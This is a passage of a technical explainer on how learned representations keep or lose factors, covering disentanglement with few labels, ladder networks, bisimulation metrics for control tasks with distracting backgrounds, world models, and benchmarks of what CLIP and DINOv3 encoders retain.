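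Some of the benefit came from the order of the values. A label that places an object at position 3 also implies that it is between positions 2 and 4, and the loss uses this information. When the researchers shuffled the order and trained on 100 images, their models beat those chosen using the mutual information gap in only 30% to 40% of trials, depending on the type of VAE.

Training on labels also made the factors easier to predict from the code. With 100 labels, it beat choosing models by the mutual information gap in only 51% to 63% of trials. With 1,000 labels, it did so in 72% to 78%.

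### Classification and reconstruction in one loss

Both this method and the linear model of Balestriero and LeCun use a loss of the general form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{labels}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unlabelled}}.$$

Labelled images contribute to both terms and unlabelled ones only to the second. In the linear model, the two terms competed for space in the code. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues, 2015) presents an early network design that reduces this competition.

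A ladder network is an autoencoder in which every encoder layer also has a direct connection to the matching decoder layer. One training step works as follows:

1. The encoder processes the clean image, and the network stores the values $z^{(l)}$ at every layer $l$.
2. The encoder processes the image again with random noise added to the input and to every layer. If the image has a label $t$, the loss includes the error in the noisy prediction $\tilde y$.
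3. The decoder works down from the top layer. At each layer it combines the noisy values with information from the layer above to estimate the clean values, $\hat z^{(l)}$.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total cost:

$$C = -\log P(\tilde y = t \mid x) + \sum_l \lambda_l \,\big\lVert z^{(l)} - \hat z^{(l)} \big\rVert^2$$

Suppose a value in one layer has variance 4 around what the layer above predicts, and the noise has variance 1. The best estimate is then 80% of the noisy value plus 20% of the prediction. The decoder gets most of the detail from the direct connection, so the top layer doesn't have to store it and has more room for information needed to predict the labels. Normalising every layer prevents the network from reducing the loss by making all its values constant.

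With this design, Rasmus and colleagues reported the best results at the time for classifying MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with few labels, using about three times as much computation as ordinary supervised training. The labels in a ladder network influence which factors reach the top layer. If they name the object, the top layer may lose information about the lighting, and a later task that needs it would have to use a lower layer.

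### Pairs of images that share some factors

Supervision can also come from pairs of images that differ in only some factors, such as two nearby frames from a video. Suppose someone turns up only the left lamp between two photographs. One number changes in a code with one coordinate per lamp, while both change in the brightness and balance code. If most pairs differ in a single lamp, the two codes no longer explain the data equally well.

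In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) prove that knowing how many factors changed in each pair of images, but not which ones, is enough to separate the factors. The theorem requires unlimited data and images that each determine all their factors. The pattern of which factors the pairs share must also distinguish each factor from the others. For example, if two lamps on one dimmer always change together, no number of pairs will separate them.

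Their method, Ada-GVAE, doesn't need the number of changes as an input. It encodes both images, measures how much each coordinate's distribution differs between them, and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences. If the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 3.0, 0.1 and 2.5, the threshold is 1.55, so the method treats the third and fifth coordinates as changed. It averages each of the other coordinates across the two images before decoding. A code that spreads one change over many coordinates will reconstruct the images poorly after this averaging, so training discourages such codes.

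The researchers trained more than 15,000 models on five data sets, including one of real photographs of a robot arm. They report that the method reliably learned disentangled representations and that they could choose good models without labels. The representations also helped with tasks such as abstract visual puzzles and predictions on data that differed from the training data.

These pairs resemble the views in contrastive learning, but the theorem about content and style concerns an encoder that keeps only what both views share, while Ada-GVAE also keeps what changed. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) had already developed a theory of when other kinds of weak supervision, including labels for some factors, matched pairs and ranked pairs, guarantee disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues assume less, because nobody has to record how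 the two images in a pair are related.

### Whether the labels chose the factors

The few-label results support half of the brute-force proposal, since a hundred labelled images can help to put known factors into separate coordinates. But the experiments hardly tested whether labels can be used to choose which factors to keep, because the images had only a handful of factors and the code had ten coordinates. Every factor could have its own coordinate, usually with some to spare. In one of the best models, the spare coordinates went unused.

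The few-label study didn't include the *Scream* images, where the shape seemed to disappear, though they would have been a better test of whether labels can recover a lost factor. The study's better predictions of the factors could mean that the code kept more information, or that it arranged the same information in a form the classifiers could use more easily.

Labelling the images also required solving the original problem first, because someone had to know the complete list of factors. With only two factors labelled on 100 images, training on the labels had no advantage over using them to choose a model. For the kitchen photographs, a complete list would include the position of every crumb. Labelling just the lamps and the mug would be practical, but it would require deciding in advance that the crumbs don't matter.

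### Five factors in a light tunnel

Causal representation learning extends this work to factors that may influence one another. Its methods are designed to recover the factors from data in which some of them have changed, from several kinds of measurement, or from sequences. Most tests have used synthetic images that match the method's assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three such methods on a physical experiment with five known factors.

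In the experiment, a camera looks down a tunnel at a lamp through two rotating polarising filters. The researchers control the lamp's red, green and blue brightness and the angles of the filters. Different settings give different images, and a simple network trained with labels recovered all five factors from new images.

The contrastive method received 60,000 real images from six conditions. The researchers had shifted one factor in five of those conditions. The average correlation between the recovered and true factors was 0.285, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.891 on simulated images of the same scenes without camera noise. The method assumes that the factors determine the image exactly, so noise in the real images is a likely cause of the low correlation.

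The multiview method trains an image encoder and a sensor encoder to agree on the factors that affect both of their inputs. It recovered the colours when the sensor input came from the light sensors. When the input came from a sensor that measured one filter's angle almost perfectly, the sensor encoder learned the angle but the image encoder did not. The image encoder seems to have lost the angle rather than mixed it with other factors. A network with the same architecture could find the angles when trained with labels, so the image contained them and the encoder was capable of extracting them.

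Gamella and colleagues conjecture that the angles are hard to learn without labels because of how they appear in the image. Most of the dimming depends on the angle between the filters, so settings of 10 and 40 degrees darken the image about as much as settings of 50 and 80. The individual angles show up only in a halo of reflections at the edge of the image.

The remaining method, CITRIS, used sequences of images and information about which factor the researchers had changed at each step. The average $r^2$ between each factor and its assigned part of the code was only 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones, so camera noise wasn't the main problem. Gamella and colleagues searched many settings and consulted the developers of the other two methods, but could not rule out that a different architecture or more data would have helped. They also note that a method that fails on a system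 as simple as the tunnel will probably fail on more complex ones, though success in the tunnel wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere.

The tunnel and the robot arm are both laboratory scenes whose factors researchers knew. The causal factors in ordinary photographs aren't labelled, which makes disentanglement much harder to measure. A researcher can label a few factors and test whether a probe recovers them, but this test doesn't cover the unlabelled factors.

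## Reward as the guide in control tasks with distracting backgrounds

Even without labels, an agent that learns by trial and error can use reward to help find the factors that matter. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action that measures how well it is doing. A factor that never affects present or future rewards can't matter to the task, although the reward doesn't directly identify which factors affect it.

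Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, used reward to decide what an encoder should keep. They worked with the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robots that an agent can control from camera images. The tasks include making a two-legged walker walk and a cheetah-like robot run. The researchers replaced the plain background with ordinary video clips. A video changes many pixels in every frame, so it is very salient under a pixel loss, but it does not affect the reward.

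### States that lead to the same rewards

Their method builds on bisimulation, a form of equivalence between states. Two states are bisimilar if, under every action, they give the same reward and lead to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. The second condition covers facts that affect the reward only later.

Exact equivalence is too strict for most control tasks, because even a tiny difference in reward separates two states. The bisimulation metric measures how far apart they are:

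$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)\big| + c\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\, d\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has only one possible outcome, $W_1$ is the distance between the two next states.

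Suppose a pole is either up or down, and a video behind it either shows a car or doesn't. The agent can hold the pole where it is or flip it, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever the pole is up. The agent's actions don't affect the video. Let $c = 0.9$.

Two states with the same pole position give equal rewards, and any action leads both to the same new pole position. If $x$ is the largest distance between two such states, then $x \le 0.9x$, so $x = 0$. If the pole positions differ, the rewards differ by 1, and after either action the positions still differ. The distance $y$ therefore satisfies $y = 0.1 + 0.9y$, so $y = 1$. The distances between the four states are:

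| | Up, car | Up, no car | Down, car | Down, no car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Up, no car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Down, car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, no car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An encoder can reproduce these distances with a single number, such as 1 for up and 0 for down. It can't also record the car, because that would separate states whose distance should be 0.

Delayed effects count for less. If two states lead to the same rewards except for a difference of 1 ten steps later, their distance is $0.1 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.035.

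### The training loss

Searching over every action is impractical when actions are continuous, as they are for robots. Deep bisimulation for control (DBC), the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the actions that the agent actually took. For two states with codes $z_i$ and $z_j$ and rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, the loss is

$$J = \Big(\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j)\big)\Big)^2.$$

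A learned dynamics model $\hat P$ predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next code, and $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for Gaussians. The bars mark values that training treats as fixed, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If two codes are 3 apart, their rewards differ by 0.5 and their predicted next codes are 2 apart, the target distance is 0.5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.48. The loss is then (3 − 2.48)² ≈ 0.27, and training moves the codes closer together.

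Training alternates between the policy, the encoder and the dynamics model. The policy learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The error in SAC's estimates of future reward also adjusts the encoder, which gives reward a second way to shape the code.

The target distances change as the agent learns, because the loss depends on the agent's actions. With the weights in this loss, the up and down states are 100 apart if the agent always holds the pole where it is, but only 1 apart if it always puts the pole up, since the rewards then differ for only one step.

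### Video backgrounds and simulated driving

Zhang and colleagues compared DBC with several alternatives on nine tasks. One was SLAC, which learns a dynamics model by reconstructing images. Two others kept DBC's architecture but replaced its loss, one with a reconstruction loss and the other with a contrastive loss. On plain backgrounds, SLAC was generally the best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, DBC performed as well as before, while the other methods began to do worse. With natural video as the background, DBC did substantially better than the rest. A DBC agent trained with the circles also coped with natural video that it had never seen.

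In a driving simulator, the agent saw a 300-degree view from five cameras and received a reward for progress along a highway and penalties for collisions and steering. Agents trained with DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC alone and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains its code to predict rewards and the next code. But DeepMDP's crashes were less severe than DBC's.

A much larger comparison, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), tested seven methods on 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC was consistently the worst, while SAC and DeepMDP did well without any bisimulation loss. Greyscale video, the usual test in this research, was barely harder than a plain background. The main tests used the same backgrounds in training and evaluation, whereas the earlier work evaluated agents on new videos, so the results don't directly contradict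 each other.

Luo and colleagues also measured how well the encoders filtered out noise. Let $P$ be the average distance between codes for the same robot state with different noise, and $N$ the average distance between codes for randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{N - P}{N + P}.$$

The measure is 1 for a perfect encoder and 0.6 if $N$ is four times $P$. Encoders trained on the bisimulation loss alone removed some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next code. The test used fresh random noise at every step, which can't help predict the next code. A predictable background would have been a harder test for the encoders trained on prediction.

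DBC performed poorly partly because its architecture lacked a layer to normalise the learned representation. On walker run, with sensor readings in place of images, adding this layer raised DBC's score from 24 to 343 out of 1,000 and DeepMDP's from 348 to 776.

### When every reward is zero

Many tasks give a reward only on success, and an untrained agent rarely succeeds. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, showed that this can destroy the representation. If the outcome of each action is certain, the average distance between states under the agent's policy is proportional to the average difference in their rewards, so both are zero if the agent never succeeds. With DBC's weights, the constant of proportionality is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

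If half of the states the agent visits give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, the average distance is 50. If one state in a thousand gives a reward, the average is 0.2. If the agent has never found a reward, the average is 0, and an encoder that gives every state the same code satisfies the loss perfectly. The agent then can't tell states apart, which makes it harder to find the reward that would separate them. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that the same collapse is possible for a related method based on cosine distance. The original metric is less vulnerable because it covers every action, including those the agent hasn't tried.

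Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also found the opposite failure. If the dynamics model predicts codes outside the current range, the target distances grow, training spreads the codes further apart, and the process can repeat without limit. This happened to DBC in a pole-balancing task where the researchers shrank the range of rewarded angles to 1% of its usual size. SAC alone solved that task.

They proposed three repairs. A limit on the length of the codes stops the runaway growth. An extra reward for reaching states that the dynamics model predicted badly encourages exploration and gives the metric some differences in reward to measure. An inverse dynamics loss, like the one in the dot test, preserves information about what the agent controls. When the researchers added distracting noise to the pole-balancing task, SAC failed too, but an agent with the length limit and the exploration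 reward still solved it. In another test, video played in the background while the agent tried to swing a pole upright for a rare reward. DBC made no progress, while the repaired version learned the task.

Other repairs change how the metric measures differences. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) compares states by what the agent can control instead of by reward. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues redefine the reward difference and adjust its weight during training. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses predicted rewards instead of observed ones and proves that the average distance then stays above zero even where all rewards are zero. This rules out complete collapse, but the distance could still reflect differences that the task doesn't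 need.

### Using the same code for another reward

A code fitted closely to one reward may be useless for another. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that a code that matches the bisimulation metric keeps everything that affects present or future reward. A code learned for walking should therefore also work for running, since both rewards depend on forward speed and whatever produces it, but not for picking up objects, because objects on the floor don't affect the reward for walking.

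They confirmed the first half of this prediction by freezing an encoder trained on walking and using it to train new policies for standing and running, which both learned successfully. They didn't test picking up objects, but the pole example shows why such a transfer would fail. If the next task rewards the agent for signalling when a car appears, the two "up" states still have the same code, so a policy that relies on this code can't tell them apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information in this way could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

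The goal image for Finn's robot had a similar limit, since it could select among the encoder's feature points but not add new ones. Reward acts while the encoder is still learning, so it can make the encoder keep a small object. But the encoder needs retraining if a new reward depends on something it dropped.

### Splitting the state into parts

Some models keep the distracting information but store it separately. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) trains two parallel models, one for the task and one for the noise, and penalises the noise model if its state can predict the reward. Denoised MDP and IFactor divide the state into parts according to whether the agent can control them and whether they affect the reward.

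*Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared these models with DreamerV3, which has a single undivided state, on tasks with varied backgrounds:

| Task | DreamerV3 | TIA | Denoised MDP | IFactor | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 167 | 122 | 133 | 145 | 195 |
| Cheetah run | 144 | 352 | 222 | 248 | 521 |
| Finger spin | 311 | 283 | 75 | 566 | 615 |
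| Walker run | 109 | 316 | 74 | 69 | 437 |

None of the three earlier models beat DreamerV3 on more than two of these tasks, so splitting the state doesn't reliably help by itself. Each score averages only three runs, and some varied widely, such as IFactor's 566 on finger spin, which has a standard deviation of 345.

*Dueling World Models* (2026) describes a JEPA whose predictor, without using reward, separates what an action changes from what would have happened under any action. It aims to keep distractors out of the action pathway but not out of the representation, so a later task might still be able to use them.

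### A theorem about task-relevant variables

These models rely on training to put each factor in the right part. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model can separate the variables a task needs from the rest. They assume that each observation determines the full latent state, that the state influences the agent's actions, and that the actions influence the tasks. A task is therefore a common effect of several actions, or what statisticians call a collider.

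Knowing the common effect of two causes makes them dependent. If we know that two laps took ten minutes in total and the first took four, we can infer that the second took six, even if neither lap influenced the other. The first theorem uses this dependence to identify which time steps belong to the same task. To test whether steps 4 and 8 share a task, we hold fixed the task variable and the neighbouring states at steps 3, 5, 7 and 9. This blocks any influence that passes through time. If the states at steps 4 and 8 still depend on each other, the two steps share a task. The theorem requires that no dependencies cancel out by coincidence and that each set of active tasks lasts at least two steps.

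The second theorem concerns the variables within one step. Suppose planning depends on a car's position $p$ but not its colour $k$. One model stores $p$ and $k$, and another stores $p + k$ and $k$. Both can explain every image, but the second needs both numbers to recover the position. A sparsity penalty on the links between latent variables and tasks therefore favours the first model. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the recovered model uses no more links than the true one, its task-relevant variables depend only on the true task-relevant variables and keep all their information. The model may still mix those variables with one another. The proof also assumes that the task's dependence on its variables varies enough from state to state.

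The paper calls the first result unsupervised, but the test needs the task variables, which someone has to observe, infer separately or supply as a list of candidates. The second theorem also assumes a model that already explains the observations completely. It addresses how relevant and irrelevant factors get mixed, but not how a code that is too small can lose a relevant factor.

The researchers tested the first theorem on synthetic sequences, where their method recovered the links between steps and tasks more accurately than three alternatives. On sports videos with overlapping interactions between players, it reached a mean average precision of 0.25, while the other methods scored between 0.09 and 0.12. To test the second theorem, they generated data in which a fifth of the latent variables were relevant. The recovered variables captured most of the information in the relevant group and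 little from the rest. In generated pictures of cats, the sparse model could add glasses, a hat or a tie, while the version without the sparsity penalty also changed features such as colour. The true latent variables for these pictures are unknown, so this test relies on visual inspection.

### World models with moving distractors

Dreamer, one of the best-known world models, learns a state $s_t$ and a memory $h_t$ by maximising

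$$\log p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t) + \log p(r_t \mid h_t, s_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\Vert\, p(s_t \mid h_t)\big).$$

The first term encourages accurate reconstruction of the image $o_t$, and the second encourages accurate prediction of the reward $r_t$. The third penalises the difference between the state inferred from the image and the state predicted from the past. As with the joint losses that combine labels and reconstruction, the balance between the terms affects which factors the state keeps.

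Deng, Jang and Ahn (2021), in *DreamerPro*, tested Dreamer with videos of moving cars in the background. They also tested TPC, which replaces reconstruction with a contrastive loss, and their own DreamerPro, which groups images into clusters and trains the state to predict each image's cluster. The scores on plain and video backgrounds were:

| Task | Dreamer | TPC | DreamerPro |
|---|---|---|---|
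| Cheetah run | 840 to 30 | 782 to 444 | 897 to 349 |
| Cup catch | 967 to 88 | 948 to 477 | 961 to 493 |
| Finger spin | 559 to 10 | 524 to 655 | 811 to 826 |
| Reacher easy | 721 to 82 | 503 to 462 | 873 to 641 |
| Walker run | 737 to 35 | 222 to 161 | 784 to 394 |

Dreamer failed even though Deng and colleagues raised the weight of the reward term to 1,000 for every model in the video test. They also report that TPC, which uses a contrastive loss, had outperformed DBC on the same data. A contrastive loss can therefore work with video backgrounds, although the contrastive version in the 2020 paper did badly.

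A world model can work without reconstruction. The survey *World Models* cites MuZero, which predicts only rewards, future returns and good actions, and plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a superhuman level. But learning from reward alone is usually slow when rewards are rare, so most designs add another signal. *MuDreamer* (2024) reports that a model without reconstruction averaged 661 on six tasks with video backgrounds, compared with 562 for DreamerPro and 453 for TPC. *MuDreamer* gave the reward loss 100 times its usual weight.

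Predicting features instead of pixels doesn't guarantee better results. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) compared Dreamer with two other models. One predicts features from a slowly changing target encoder, and the other maximises the information its state carries about patches of future images. All three reached similar scores on plain backgrounds. With simple moving distractors, the feature predictor barely improved during training on any of the three tasks. The paper suggests that it lowered its loss by encoding the distractors' motion, much as the JEPAs in the dot test could lower theirs by copying a fixed background. The patch-based model matched or beat Dreamer on two tasks, with a clear lead on cheetah run.

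*Segment to Focus* (2026) examines models that watch videos and infer a code for the action between frames. With an ordinary reconstruction loss, the model reproduced the background video and the camera shake, so the action code had to carry that information. When the loss covered only the pixels inside a mask around the robot, the model drew the robot sharply and everything else as a vague texture. A loss like this would also leave out any object the robot needed that was outside the mask.

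The hardest distractors look and move like the object that matters. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds such objects to three planning tasks, at eight levels of difficulty. Existing world models trained on clean scenes planned much worse as the distractors increased. The paper's model, ConfigWM, uses a query describing the task to select the relevant parts of the state before it learns how they change. When trained only on clean scenes, it did about as well with distractors as when it had trained with them.

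## Whether larger image encoders keep the details that smaller ones lose

Reward can guide an encoder only after someone has chosen a task. For unsupervised training, the textbook suggested making the representation much larger, so that it also holds factors nobody has asked about yet. Image encoders have since grown from tens of millions of parameters to several billion. Much of the evidence on what the larger ones keep comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and its successors.

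### What captions make salient

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder on images and their captions. Each encoder produces one vector per input, and training compares every image in a batch with every caption. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) explains that the contrastive loss applies twice, once to pick the right caption for each image and once to pick the right image for each caption. SigLIP, a later family of encoders, scores each combination of image and caption separately, so its loss depends less on batch size.

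A fact about an image lowers this loss only if it helps match the image to its caption. A photograph might show a dog on a beach, facing left. Captions often mention dogs and beaches, but rarely which way a dog is facing. If one caption in a thousand mentions the direction, and the direction then decides between two captions that otherwise fit equally well, encoding it lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69, for that image, but by only 0.0007 averaged over all images.

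### Images that CLIP confuses

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost alike but people can easily tell apart. Using DINOv2, which learns without captions, as a reference, they searched two large image collections for pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They then inspected pairs by hand and built the MMVP benchmark by writing 300 questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

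They put the questions to multimodal language models, which combine a language model with an image encoder, often CLIP. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and even GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. Scores can fall below 25% because a model that can't tell two images apart will often give the same answer for both and get the pair wrong.

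With GPT-4's help, the researchers sorted the differences into nine patterns: orientation, the presence of a feature, an object's state, number, relative position, colour, structure, written text and viewpoint. They built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test CLIP-type models without a large language model. It has 15 pairs for each pattern, and the model must match two images to two short descriptions. These are some of the scores with images of 224 by 224 pixels:

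| Model | Parameters, including text encoder | Orientation | State | Colour | Viewpoint | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 0.4 billion | 13.3% | 20.0% | 53.3% | 13.3% | 19.3% |
| MetaCLIP, smaller | 0.4 billion | 13.3% | 66.7% | 46.7% | 13.3% | 23.7% |
| MetaCLIP, larger | 1.0 billion | 6.7% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% | 25.2% |
| SigLIP | 0.9 billion | 26.7% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
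| DFN | 1.0 billion | 20.0% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 39.3% |
| EVA02 | 5.0 billion | 13.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Tong and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data helped with only two patterns, colour and state, although viewpoint also improved in SigLIP and DFN. The models also differ in their data and training methods, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. The two MetaCLIP models come closest to isolating it, and the larger one matched 34 of the 135 pairs correctly, compared with 32 for the smaller. Higher resolution didn't help either, and DFN's average fell to 34.8% with images of 378 by 378 pixels.

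The scores for single patterns are coarse, since one pair changes them by 6.7 points. Zhang and colleagues, whose staged training raised CLIP's average to 32.6%, measured the original model at 26.7% for orientation and 40.0% for colour. Tong and colleagues had measured it at 13.3% and 53.3%. The two averages were much closer, at 20.0% and 19.3%.

*un²CLIP* (2025) notes that the benchmark's pairs were chosen adversarially against the original CLIP, so a low score for that model partly reflects how the pairs were chosen. The selection excluded pairs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates, so the benchmark can't show which of the two encoders loses more detail.

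### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use MMVP-VLM, often to test ways of improving older encoders. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained three CLIP models to arrange images more like DINOv2 does, which raised their average scores by 2.2 to 3.0 points. In *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six encoders from the OpenAI CLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP families. The highest average was 41.5%, from a SigLIP model which started at 37.8%. The benchmark's image pairs are still hard for these older encoders, but these results don't include later ones such as SigLIP 2.

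Some of these repairs made the encoder much worse at classification. GenHancer, one of the methods that Han and colleagues built on, uses the encoder's vector to guide an image generator that reconstructs the picture, so the vector has to contain more detail. It raised the smaller MetaCLIP model's average on MMVP-VLM from 23.7% to 28.2%. But when Han and colleagues tested the resulting encoder on 26 classification data sets without giving it labelled examples, its accuracy was only 20.7%. They then changed the loss so that reconstructions guided by two views of one image had to be more alike than those guided by different images. With this change, the model scored 31.8% on MMVP-VLM and 72.4% on classification.

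*Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) introduced a successor called LazyBench, which contains yes-or-no questions about pairs of images with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99. Its images were also selected by CLIP similarity, so it has some of the same bias.

### Details that are present but hard to use

CLIP may still encode the difference between two images whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Suppose the two vectors have length 1 and agree on every coordinate but one, which is 0.158 for a dog facing left and −0.158 for a dog facing right. Their similarity is 1 − 2 × 0.158² = 0.95, yet a linear probe can tell which way the dog faces without error. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) reports that even SigLIP 2 often makes two images of the same class less similar than two images of different classes. It describes this as normal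 for a general-purpose encoder, which has to record more than the class.

In some cases the image encoder keeps the details but the language model fails to use them. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), multimodal models often failed questions about simple shapes, such as how many times two lines cross. Yet linear probes on the image encoders of two small multimodal models solved two of the tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the encoders had kept the information. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that these models turn whatever they can name into a word and then compare the words, which loses differences that have no name. Training on the comparison itself can help. *Img-Diff* (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on differences between similar images, and the fine-tuned model outscored the 13-billion-parameter version on MMVP.

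This can't explain the failures on MMVP-VLM, which involves no large language model. Tong and colleagues also found a correlation above 0.7 between CLIP's scores on the nine patterns and those of LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP. But MMVP-VLM tests only how well CLIP's vectors match descriptions. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) points out that this matching depends on linear properties of the vectors, while a language model can also use information stored in nonlinear form.

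### Larger encoders trained without captions

The main test of size without captions is *DINOv3*, from Meta. Its largest encoder has 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as DINOv2's. It learns by comparing views of an image and by predicting the features of hidden patches. Meta's researchers froze this encoder and several others and fitted simple readouts to them. Segmentation is the overlap between predicted and true regions, the depth error is in metres, and the last column measures how well the encoder finds other photographs of the same Oxford landmark:

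| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet, corrected labels | Segmentation | Indoor depth error | Landmark retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, trained with captions | about 1 billion | 90.5% | 42.7 | 0.494 | 25.1 |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | 89.9% | 49.5 | 0.372 | 58.2 |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | 88.6% | 42.7 | 0.466 | 31.2 |
| DINOv3 | 6.7 billion | 90.4% | 55.9 | 0.309 | 60.7 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.3 billion | 90.2% | 54.9 | 0.352 | 63.1 |
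| DINOv3, small | 0.02 billion | 87.0% | 47.0 | 0.403 | 49.5 |

SigLIP 2 and the largest DINOv3 are almost equal at naming objects but differ greatly on segmentation, depth and landmarks, probably because a caption is more likely to name a church than to describe its outline or distance. The gap exists even though SigLIP 2 doesn't learn from captions alone. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), its training also includes self-distillation and masked prediction, which improve its local features.

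A larger encoder doesn't necessarily keep more detail. Like DINOv2, Web-DINO learns without captions, and it has over six times as many parameters, but it did worse on every measure in the table.

*DINOv3* describes one way a large encoder can lose detail during long training. Classification kept improving, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. The patch vectors had become more like the vector for the whole image, so they contained less information about their own part of it. The risk is greater for small objects, because only a few patches cover them.

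The remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the encoder with an earlier version of itself. Let the rows of $X_S$ be the current patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and those of $X_G$ the earlier ones. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2.$$

Each entry of these matrices is the similarity between two patches. Suppose a picture has two patches of sky and one of a kite, and the kite's similarity to each sky patch has risen from 0.1 to 0.7. Each of those pairs appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 4 × 0.6² = 1.44. The vectors may still change, as long as the similarities stay close to their earlier values. In the best setting, using this loss raised the segmentation score from 50.3 to 55.7 and lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 88.2% to 88.0%.

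The evidence on small objects is less direct. A detector with a frozen encoder and 100 million trainable parameters scored 65.6 on COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs. A 300-million-parameter encoder reached 65.4 after full fine-tuning. The scores average over objects of all sizes, so the difference could come from large ones. The detector also enlarges each photograph to 2,048 pixels, so a ball 20 pixels wide in a 640-pixel photograph becomes 64 pixels wide and spans four patches instead of little more than one.

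### Parameters, dimensions and patches

The size of an encoder can refer to at least three things: the number of weights that compute the representation (its parameters), the number of coordinates in each vector (its embedding dimension), and the number of patches, which determines how many vectors describe one image. The largest DINOv3 encoder has 6.7 billion parameters and produces 4,096 numbers for each patch. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 1,024 patches, so its representation contains 4.2 million numbers, more than five times as many as the image itself. MMVP-VLM, by contrast, tests a single vector for the whole image, and in OpenAI's model that vector has 768 numbers.

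*Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) makes it possible to separate parameters from patches, because it tests SigLIP encoders of two sizes at several resolutions inside multimodal models:

| Parameters | Patches | Questions about text in images | Locating described objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 million | 196 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| 93 million | 256 | 35.0 | 46.1 |
| 93 million | 576 | 44.4 | 53.9 |
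| 428 million | 256 | 42.1 | 44.3 |

When both encoders used 256 patches, the larger one was 7 points better at questions about text but slightly worse at locating objects. Giving the smaller encoder 576 patches instead of 256 improved its text score by 9 points and its object-location score by 8. The extra patches come from higher-resolution images, which also contain more detail, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the detail and how much from the number of patches.

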